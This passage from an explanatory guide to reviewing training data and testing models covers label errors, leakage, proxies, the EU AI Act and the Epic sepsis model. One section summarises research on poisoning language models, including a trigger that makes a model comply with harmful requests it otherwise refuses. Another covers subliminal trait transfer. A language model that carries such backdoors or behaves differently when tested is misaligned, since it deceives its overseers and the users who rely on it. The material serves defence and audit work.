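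Labels can be wrong or mean different things in different places. In the study by Zech and colleagues, people in Indiana labelled the images by hand after reading the radiologists' reports. The NIH used a program with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, the researchers trained a program on 405 reports they had labelled themselves. This program counted an image as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some of Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate may reflect a looser definition rather than sicker patients.

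The lender has a similar choice, because "default" could mean a payment 90 days late or a loan it has written off. A reviewer can check the labels by relabelling a random sample. If 20 of 500 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%, and the true rate is probably between about 2.5% and 6%. The reviewer should also calculate the rate for each source and group.

To judge coverage, the reviewer compares the data with the people and conditions the model will have to handle. A large dataset can still contain few examples of a particular group. If 1% of the borrowers in a dataset of 20,000 past loans were newly self-employed, and 5% of those defaulted, the model had only ten defaults to learn from for this group. If all the loans date from years of low interest rates, the data also provides little evidence of how borrowers cope when rates are high.

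The reviewer also looks for leakage, where information from the test data, or from after the event being predicted, gets into training. Duplicates are a common cause. The NIH images came from 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 images each. If Zech and colleagues had randomly split the images, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, a patient with four images would have had a 59% chance of appearing in both sets. The model could then have scored well by recognising patients. They avoided this by keeping all of each patient's images in one set.

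Leakage can also come from inputs that aren't available when the decision is made. Zech and colleagues mention that many NIH images of patients with a collapsed lung show the chest tube used to treat it. A model that learned to look for the tube could miss the condition in an untreated emergency patient. The lender would make the same mistake if it trained its model on the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower, since it sends them only after a missed payment.

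Finally, some variables act as proxies that stand in for sensitive data. Burt and colleagues advise organisations to restrict sensitive data such as race or gender and to look for proxies such as postcodes. The lender can do this by training a separate model to predict the protected trait from the remaining columns. If that model succeeds, deleting the sensitive column did not remove the information. The reviewer needs the trait data for this check, even if the lending model must not use it. Images can also reveal traits that no column records. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray.

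The same idea works for shortcuts in images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes small test models, each of which checks for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a test model can tell positive cases from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists put together, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Finding no shortcuts rules out only the properties that were tested.

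Automation can help people review large collections. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) presents free software that screens X-ray datasets and suggests which images people should check by hand. Another approach is to hide parts of the images and measure how the model's accuracy changes. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), this gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the accuracy scores showed no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The researchers warn that a shortcut may be hard to detect when it is in the same part of the image as the disease.

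### Specifying what data is needed

A reviewer can judge coverage only if someone has specified what the data should cover. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people about how they specify such data for safety-critical systems. Most worked on cars or telecommunications networks, and two were academics with industry experience.

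Four interviewees said they lacked guidelines for selecting data. Some teams relied on habits that had developed over time without anyone properly writing them down. Six interviewees said that nobody had specified how varied the data should be or when it would be complete. One team had agreed to collect images in "varying weather conditions", and the interviewee asked what that meant. Another interviewee wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A requirement that images contain a road did not specify what kind of road.

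The number of possible combinations of conditions grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light and four road surfaces make 60 combinations, and adding ten traffic situations makes 600. The team also has to decide whether to keep snow at night as rare in the data as it is on the road, which would leave few examples, or to make it more common because mistakes in those conditions are more dangerous. Three interviewees were not even sure which conditions the system was supposed to handle.

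Five interviewees got little help from safety standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in cars, gives guidance on acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes a development process for software. One interviewee said it did not cover whether training data is representative.

Heyn and colleagues recommend a more systematic process that lets a company trace each data requirement to a requirement for the whole system. They also cite research showing that a balanced dataset does not prevent bias, because developers often do not know which features to balance. At Mount Sinai, for instance, the researchers could not have balanced the scanners' colour schemes before they knew the schemes differed. The interviews show that these difficulties exist but not how common they are, because Heyn and colleagues conducted only ten and the companies helped choose the interviewees.

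### Documenting the data, and Article 10

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset should come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. The dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses it suits and who maintains it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and datasets, encourages developers to publish "dataset cards", which serve a similar purpose.

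Burt and colleagues want organisations to document a dataset's contents, how fresh the data must be, which other systems supply it, and where it includes personal information and why. Their checklist includes whether staff can still obtain or recreate the data used to train the model. Without that data, a later reviewer can check only what earlier staff wrote down. DeGrave and colleagues call for medical datasets to include routine information about patients, hospitals and image processing, so that experts can predict which shortcuts a model is likely to learn.

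A datasheet is limited by what its writers know. If Mount Sinai's staff had written one before anyone examined the images, they might not have thought to mention the inverted colours.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act makes much of this work a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, covering the data they use for training, validation and testing. Providers must manage how they collect and prepare the data, know where it came from and state what they assume it measures. They must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures against them. They must also identify gaps in the data and decide how to address them.

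The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, as far as the purpose requires. A lender could not assume, for example, that loan records from one country would suit applicants in another. But the article gives no number for "sufficiently", so providers face the same question as the engineers Heyn and colleagues interviewed. If the lender buys its model, the duty falls mainly on the supplier.

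### A few poisoned documents among millions

The review methods above work best when staff can examine all the data, or when a fault is common enough for a sample to reveal it. Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, and somebody may have tampered with a tiny part of it. In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds or changes training examples to make the model misbehave. The attacker may create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it.

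*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about as many poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers used to measure such attacks by the share of the data that an attacker controlled, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The training text grew with the model, from roughly 12 billion tokens to 260 billion (a token is a word or part of a word). It included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, and the team repeated each configuration three times.

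The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. They used poisoned examples to train a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came first. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

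Reading a random sample would be a poor defence. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training text would contain about 260 million documents. The gibberish would be obvious to anyone who saw it, but a reviewer who read 10,000 documents would have only about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. Automated filters can search the whole collection, but the people who build them need some idea of what to look for.

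Souly and colleagues showed that an attacker needs few documents to plant a simple backdoor, but not that the backdoor would still work in a finished product. They did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining would survive the later training that developers use to make models safe and helpful. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards.

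### Traits in data that looks unrelated

Reviewers can at least see a poisoned document if they find it, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where reading every example might not help. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same underlying model and never receives the owl instruction, but after fine-tuning it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

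The effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained a student model on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When they adjusted all the student's parameters, it named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time. When they left those parameters unchanged and trained a very small add-on, called an adapter, it did so 87% of the time. They chose the training settings that produced the strongest effect in each case, so 87% is higher than a developer should typically expect.

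In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) consider subliminal learning fragile. They found that it disappeared without LoRA, the usual method for training adapters. It also depended on the standing instruction that told the student model which assistant it was. In one experiment, a student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers when the instruction was the same in training and testing, but in only 0.9% when the instruction was different in testing.

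Feng and colleagues dispute that the method alone causes the transfer. They obtained stronger transfer with other methods that restrict how a model adapts to its data, and by adding more distinct examples. A student whose parameters were all adjustable also picked up the trait, but it needed far more data than a student with a small adapter. Both teams agree that the fully adjustable student did not pick up the trait from the smaller datasets. The dispute matters to reviewers because developers often use adapters to save money and usually regard more data as an improvement.

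Researchers also disagree about how well the traits are hidden. Feng and colleagues describe a related experiment in which the teacher wrote ordinary answers instead of numbers. Another model removed answers that hinted at the teacher's preference, but the student still picked up the preference. A follow-up investigation found subtle traces in the remaining text that human readers and language models could often identify.

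*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in number lists as invisible to human inspection and recommends using the model itself to find them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports some success with an automated search for the instruction the teacher received. The method recovered the approximate instruction from the data even when students trained on that data did not pick up the trait, so a reviewer who relies on it may flag a trait the model never learned.

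Knowing where the data came from is useful even if nobody can see the pattern. Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student come from the same underlying model. A reviewer who knows that a model generated the training data, and which model it was, can ask what instructions it had and whether the student is related to it. If the lender fine-tuned a language model on artificial customer letters from a supplier, it would need this information as well as the letters.

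The lender's loan records are much easier to review, because staff can check every row for duplicates, missing groups and inputs recorded too late. They might find that customers from one broker default five times as often as the rest, and that this broker's forms always round income to the nearest thousand. The model could then have learned to penalise round incomes, or to compare income with debt, which is a better reason to predict default. Both patterns are in the data, and every record may be correct, so the lender has to run the model to find out which one it uses, for example on applications that differ only in whether the income is rounded.

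## Testing the model from the outside

To find out whether its model penalises round incomes, the lender can take 500 old applications with round incomes and add £40 to each income, so that £31,000 becomes £31,040. It then runs the model on both versions. An extra £40 a year should barely affect anyone's ability to repay, so if the predicted risk falls sharply, the model is using the rounding. As a control, the lender also adds £40 to incomes that were not round.

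### Changing the inputs

Engineers call this method sensitivity analysis. The tester changes one input, keeps the others fixed and records how far the output moves. The test doesn't require knowing who repaid, so the lender can include applications it refused. The result shows how much an input matters to the model, but not whether it should matter. The altered cases have to be realistic. If the tester raises an income from £20,000 to £80,000 but leaves the job and rent unchanged, the altered case will resemble few real applicants, and the result will be a poor guide to how the model treats high earners.

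In a stress test, the tester runs extreme, rare or damaged cases, such as an applicant with no income, a form with half the fields missing, or debts recalculated as if interest rates had risen by three points. Often nobody knows the right output for such a case, but the tester may know which way the output should move when an input changes. An extra £5,000 of debt should not make an applicant look safer. If it does in 300 of 10,000 applications, staff can investigate those 300. In the pneumonia project, a rule that adding a serious illness must never lower the predicted risk could have flagged asthma, lung disease and chest pain even if nobody had suspected them.

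Stress tests can reveal a fault but cannot measure how often it will occur, because the tester picked the cases for their difficulty. To estimate an error rate, the lender needs ordinary cases with known outcomes.

### Held-out and later records

A lender's developers usually test a model on a random share of the old loan records, which they hold back from training. They run the model on these loans and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. The Federal Reserve also mentions "out-of-time" testing, which uses records from a later period. The lender could train its model on loans from 2019 to 2022, test it on held-back loans from those years, and then test it on loans from 2023 and 2024. If accuracy drops in the later years, borrowers' behaviour may have changed, or the first test may have been too easy because the same people appeared in both the training and test data.

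The later-period test is closer to real use, since the model will always be used on people who apply after its training data ends. But a loan can take years to go bad, so even the latest usable records are somewhat old. Both tests also leave out applicants the lender refused. To learn about them, the lender would have to approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

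### Results by subgroup

A good overall score can hide a very poor one for a small group, such as the 1% of the lender's applicants who are newly self-employed. The model is right for 60% of them and 98.4% of everyone else, so its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 98.4% + 0.01 × 60% = 98.0%.

The model makes the wrong decision for 400 of these 1,000 people. If it were as accurate for them as for everyone else, its overall accuracy would rise only to 98.4%, a difference few people would notice.

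The remedy is to calculate the error rate for each group separately, but a random test set may contain too few people from a small group. Among 3,000 test cases there would be about 30 newly self-employed applicants. If the model got 12 of them wrong, the measured error rate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. That is enough to suggest a problem but not to tell whether a fix has worked. With 400 such applicants, the margin would be about five percentage points either way.

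Epic, a US company that supplies hospitals with electronic records, also sells models that warn of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of Epic's model for children on 166,943 emergency visits in New York. The model caught 36% of sepsis cases overall but only 22% of those among Black children. Only 189 visits involved sepsis, so the subgroup figures are uncertain. If 50 of those 189 children were Black, the true rate for Black children could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

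Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model treats 20 groups equally well and the tester checks each one at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse by luck. The tester should therefore choose the important groups beforehand and confirm any surprising result on fresh data. Choosing them takes knowledge of the business, because the tester will calculate a separate error rate for a group such as the newly self-employed only if someone thinks of it.

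### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a tester is looking for a rare and serious failure, such as approving an applicant who has no income, and finds none. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

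The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A single failure would raise it to about 1.6 in 1,000. The weld network made no errors on 60 images of one defect, which supports only an error rate below 5% for that defect. Similarly, 3,000 tests of the lender's model without a failure would include about 30 newly self-employed applicants, and the bound for them would be 10%.

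Very low failure rates take too many tests to confirm. To support a rate below one in a million, the lender would need three million tests without a failure, or 30 years of applications. For one failure in a billion hours of operation, the kind of target used in aviation, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single system. They can run many copies at once, but they have to start again whenever the model changes, because the earlier results apply to the previous version.

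The bound also depends on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the tests are independent. If 3,000 X-rays come from 1,000 patients and the model tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the images provide about as much evidence as 1,000 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. The second is that the tests reflect the conditions in which the model is used. Suppose the lender starts accepting applications through a new website, which brings in 5% of its customers, and the model fails seriously on 10% of those customers. The overall rate is then at least 5 in 1,000, five times the bound, even though the 3,000 tests and the arithmetic were sound.

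*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan switched off alerts from Epic's adult sepsis model in April 2020, less than a month after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said they were getting too many. The model may have become less accurate when the mix of patients suddenly changed. But more than a quarter of people in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave died or needed intensive care, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, even if there were too many for staff to handle.

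### Comparison with a challenger model

When an organisation compares its model with a challenger, the tester concentrates on the cases where only one model is right, because the others do not show which is more accurate. Suppose the lender tries both models on 10,000 old loans. Only the opaque model is right in 250 cases, and only the simple one in 150, so the opaque model leads by 100 cases, or one percentage point. The standard error of that lead is the square root of 250 + 150, which is 20 cases, or 0.2 points, so the true advantage is probably between 0.6 and 1.4 points.

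The 150 cases that only the simple model got right are worth examining. If 40 of them are newly self-employed applicants, the lender has found a group that the complex model handles poorly, even if nobody had suspected it beforehand. But the comparison cannot reveal a fault that both models share. In the pneumonia project, the logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, so both it and the neural network would have rated asthmatics as low risk.

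### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's adult sepsis model is a good example of a model that was externally validated at a new site. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk every 15 to 20 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets. It was a form of logistic regression, which people can interpret in principle, but it was proprietary, so outsiders had to test it by examining its scores.

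Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's own hospital and published the results in June 2021. They used nearly 40,000 adult hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of them. They defined sepsis much as US health authorities do and excluded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the AUC as 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold in Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 1,000 stays, it would flag about 180 patients, about 22 of them with sepsis, and miss nearly 50 others who develop it.

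Singh attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Its developers had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's argument that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid-response team. A higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic added that even in this set-up the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, which measures ranking across all thresholds,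 and a higher threshold would have missed still more cases. The objection about tuning is stronger, because the study did not test a tuned model.

In later tests, the model's results depended heavily on where and when testers measured them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common or more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC in earlier outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

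Even within one hospital, the model's measured accuracy depended on when its scores were taken. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adult patients in which the model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as tests and treatments, in which case it could give them little warning despite its high AUC over the whole stay.

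Epic had begun work on a new version before the 2021 study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. The new model combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the old one, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment:

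| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians suspected sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems. The new one was better at every site and lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). But no single threshold would have suited all four systems. Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would have caught well under 60% of cases. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before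 a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on such early scores. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The alerts were live during this study, which may have inflated the model's measured performance. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem with a silent test, in which the model scored patients in 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals while its scores stayed hidden from clinicians. Its AUC was 0.89 on the definition it had been trained to predict, and 0.85 and 0.94 on two other common definitions. On the definition used in training, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the test included only scores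 from before the first lactate order.

The overall figure also made the model look better than it was because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, almost none of whom had sepsis. The model could fairly easily rank these people below the very ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who included most of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75.

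A review of 22 outside tests of Epic's tools put the average AUC of the sepsis model at 0.65. Epic replies in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those studies examined its first-generation models. The objection is fair for the new version, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations still used the old one in August 2025. Their study was not designed to show whether either version saves lives.

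### When equal scores hide different models

Developers who retrain an opaque model on the same data could get one that behaves differently without noticing. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained sets of models that differed only in details such as the random numbers used to set the initial parameters. The models in a set scored about the same on ordinary tests but performed differently on stress tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

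Suppose, for example, that customers of the broker whose forms round incomes also have high debts for their income. One model might learn to use debt and another to use rounding. As long as both signs identify the same people, the two models will get the same score, and the lender will have no reason to prefer either. If the broker then redesigns its form to ask for exact incomes, the first model will work as before, but the second will start approving this broker's risky customers.

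A developer can look for this problem by training, say, ten copies from different random starting points and running them all on the same stress cases. Where the copies disagree, the training data did not determine what the model should do, and the ordinary test score does not show which copy is right. Agreement is less conclusive, because all ten may have learned the same shortcut. A hospital or lender that buys one finished model has to rely on the supplier to run this test.

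### How much access auditors need

People disagree about how much a supplier should reveal. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors cannot audit a model thoroughly if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. They want auditors to be able to examine and modify the model's parameters, and to see how the developers built it, including their data and documentation.

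Access to the parameters makes the search for faults more efficient. If a neural network has 4,000 inputs, an auditor with query access needs 4,000 extra runs to test them one at a time for a single patient. An auditor with the parameters can calculate the effect of a small change in each input with one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Internal signals may also reveal things that ordinary tests miss, particularly if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that researchers had given a hidden trigger. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal signals whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99.

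The opposing argument is that a model does harm only through its outputs, so auditors should measure those. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, a patient or borrower would have no reason to care how they differed inside. But no auditor can try every input, and the disagreement is about how to judge the untested ones. Defenders of outside testing can point out that auditors cannot yet reliably predict a model's outputs on those inputs from its internals either. Barez and colleagues, who favour studying models from the inside, acknowledge that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding how systems work inside makes them safer.

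Outside auditors often cannot inspect a model's internal workings. The Federal Reserve accepts that a supplier may withhold its code, data or method from a bank, but advises the bank to learn about the model's design and development data and to keep comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes.

The sepsis model shows both the value and the limits of testing from the outside. Using only scores and patient records, the Michigan researchers found a serious weakness that Epic's own figures had not shown. But the explanation came from knowing how Epic had labelled its training data, which queries would not have revealed directly. Wong and colleagues add that the first version used antibiotics as an input, which may have contributed to its poor results. A hospital that could read the model's weights might have spotted this before using it, but would still have needed its own patients' records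 to find out that the AUC fell to 0.53 for scores produced before anyone ordered a blood culture.

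## Explanation tools as a means of inspection

Explanation tools can suggest which inputs to try first when a tester cannot try them all. They work on a finished model and estimate which parts of an input mattered to the output, or what change to the input would have produced a different output. These estimates are called post-hoc explanations because the tool produces them after the model has given its answer.

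Explanation tools do not make a model interpretable. If a tool reports that debt added 25 points to one applicant's risk score, the lender still cannot tell how many points the same debt would add for the next applicant.

Lenders use explanation tools anyway, partly because they have to give people reasons for their decisions. US law requires notices that explain many refusals of credit, and Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, suggest using the tools to rank a model's inputs for these notices. Two of the three worked for H2O.ai, which sells machine-learning software. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could use complex systems provided they also use explanation tools and recognise the tools' limits.

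Ward's University of York guidance, *Interpretability techniques*, advises organisations to decide who needs to understand what before they choose a tool. An accident investigator needs a local explanation, which covers a single decision, while a validator usually needs a global one, which describes the model's general behaviour.

### Feature importance and SHAP

Feature importance scores show how much each input, or feature, matters to a model. In one simple version, the tester shuffles the debt column of the test data so that every applicant gets someone else's debt. If accuracy then falls from 98% to 95%, the model depends on debt for three percentage points of its accuracy. For images, tools often draw a heatmap highlighting the regions that most influence the output.

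SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, answers a question about one case: how much did each input move this score away from the typical score? It borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The tool reveals the inputs one at a time, records how far each one moves the score, and averages the results over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

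Here φᵢ is the contribution of input *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs. The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. v(S) is the score based only on the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose a lender's risk score uses only debt and missed payments. For one applicant, the score is 10 with neither known, 30 with only debt known, 20 with only missed payments known, and 50 with both. With two inputs there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

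φ(debt) = ½ × (30 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 20) = 25

φ(missed payments) = ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 30) = 15

The contributions add up to 40, the difference between 50 and 10. But on their own, the two inputs would add only 20 and 10 points. The other 10 points come from their combination, and SHAP divides them equally between the two inputs. Someone who sees only the 25 and the 15 cannot tell that the inputs interact. Replacing this applicant's debt with a typical amount would lower the score by 30 points, not 25.

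*InstaSHAP* (2025) offers a practical check for this problem. The user trains a generalised additive model (GAM), a readable model that gives each input its own curve. SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset if the GAM easily matches the opaque model's accuracy, and the user should be wary if it cannot. But a lender whose data passes the check also has a readable model that is just as accurate, and could use that instead.

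An exact SHAP calculation requires a score for every combination of inputs. The pneumonia data has 46 inputs, which make about 70 trillion combinations, so SHAP software generally uses approximations or shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

### What replaces a missing input

Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so an explanation tool has to fill in a value for each input it treats as unknown. When inputs are correlated, the value it chooses can change the explanation.

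Suppose half of a lender's applicants come through one broker. Of these, 90% state a round income, compared with 10% of the others. The model gives a risk score of 50 to anyone with a round income and 10 to everyone else, and ignores the broker. For a broker's customer with a round income, the tool could fill in missing values from all applicants at random, or only from applicants who match on the known input:

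| | Values from all applicants | Values from matching applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither input known | 30 | 30 |
| Score with only round income known | 50 | 50 |
| Score with only broker known | 30 | 46 |
| Score with both known | 50 | 50 |
| Contribution of round income | 20 | 12 |
| Contribution of broker | 0 | 8 |

The 46 is the average score of the broker's customers, 90% of whom score 50 and 10% of whom score 10. With matching applicants, the explanation attributes 8 points to the broker, although the model never uses it. Both columns are correct. The first shows what the model uses, and the second shows how each fact changes an observer's estimate of the score. A lender checking whether the model relies on a shortcut needs the first column. If it used the second to check for discrimination, it could wrongly conclude that the model was using a protected trait.

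Filling in values from all applicants creates unusual applicants, such as broker's customers with exact incomes. The training data contained few of these, so the model's scores for them may be erratic.

Correlation can also hide an important input. If the data records the same fact in two columns, the model may use both, and each will look less important than the fact really is.

### LIME and counterfactual explanations

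LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the model near a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights of the simple model show which way the score tends to move when each input changes a little.

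The answer depends on what "a little" means. Suppose the risk score jumps from 10 to 50 when debt passes £20,000, and the applicant owes £15,000. If the copies have debts between £13,000 and £17,000, LIME will show no effect from debt. If they range from £5,000 to £25,000, it will show that debt raises the risk. The user should also check how well the simple model fits. In an example from Hall and colleagues, it accounted for 73% of the variation in the predictions it was meant to explain, which they considered a relatively good fit.

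A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have produced a different decision, such as "with £5,000 more income, you would have got the loan". If *x* is the application, *f* is the model and *d* measures the distance between two applications, the tool looks for the application *c* that

minimises d(x, c), subject to f(c) ≠ f(x).

A counterfactual suits a refused applicant, who wants to know what to change. The lender can also check it by running the model on the changed application. But someone has to decide how to compare £5,000 of income with, say, two more years in a job, and exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. It also gives only one way to change the decision, and there may be many others.

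A strange counterfactual can expose a fault in a model. If the smallest change that would get a loan applicant approved is raising their income from £31,000 to £31,040, the model probably penalises round incomes.

### Who uses the tools, and how they check them

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of these hoped the tools would help them debug poorly performing models. Organisations that had deployed explanations most often used feature importance, usually in the form of Shapley values. The users were mostly the engineers who built the models. Loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators also used explanations, but the people affected by the decisions rarely saw the explanations.

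One company that worked with lenders had found that LIME's explanations did not fit human intuition. Before launch, it had risk analysts review Shapley values to confirm that the model used the same inputs a person would. Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations generally treated expert judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. This is risky because a surprising explanation can come from a faulty model as well as a bad tool. A hospital that dismissed every surprising explanation as a tool error would have missed the asthma rule.

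Explanations also help colleagues work together. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) found that teams further from a model's development accepted its limitations more easily once explanations had given them some trust in it.

More recently, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc methods (*Position*, 2026). Twenty-four worked in universities and only six in industry, so the survey is a poor guide to what companies do. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. Only three mentioned complying with regulations. Feature attribution, which includes SHAP and LIME, was again the most popular approach, with 24 users. They named 16 different techniques. UK financial firms seem to have similar preferences. A 2024 survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues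 found that they mostly used feature importance and SHAP.

The respondents chose their methods mainly for convenience. Eighteen cited easy implementation or good documentation and 16 cited popularity, while only ten cited rigorous research. They could give more than one answer when asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

| Check | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
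| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but the explanations matched their expectations | 5 |
| Did not check and were unsure | 3 |

Fifteen respondents said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality, but 26 said the explanation tools had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

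### How explanations go wrong

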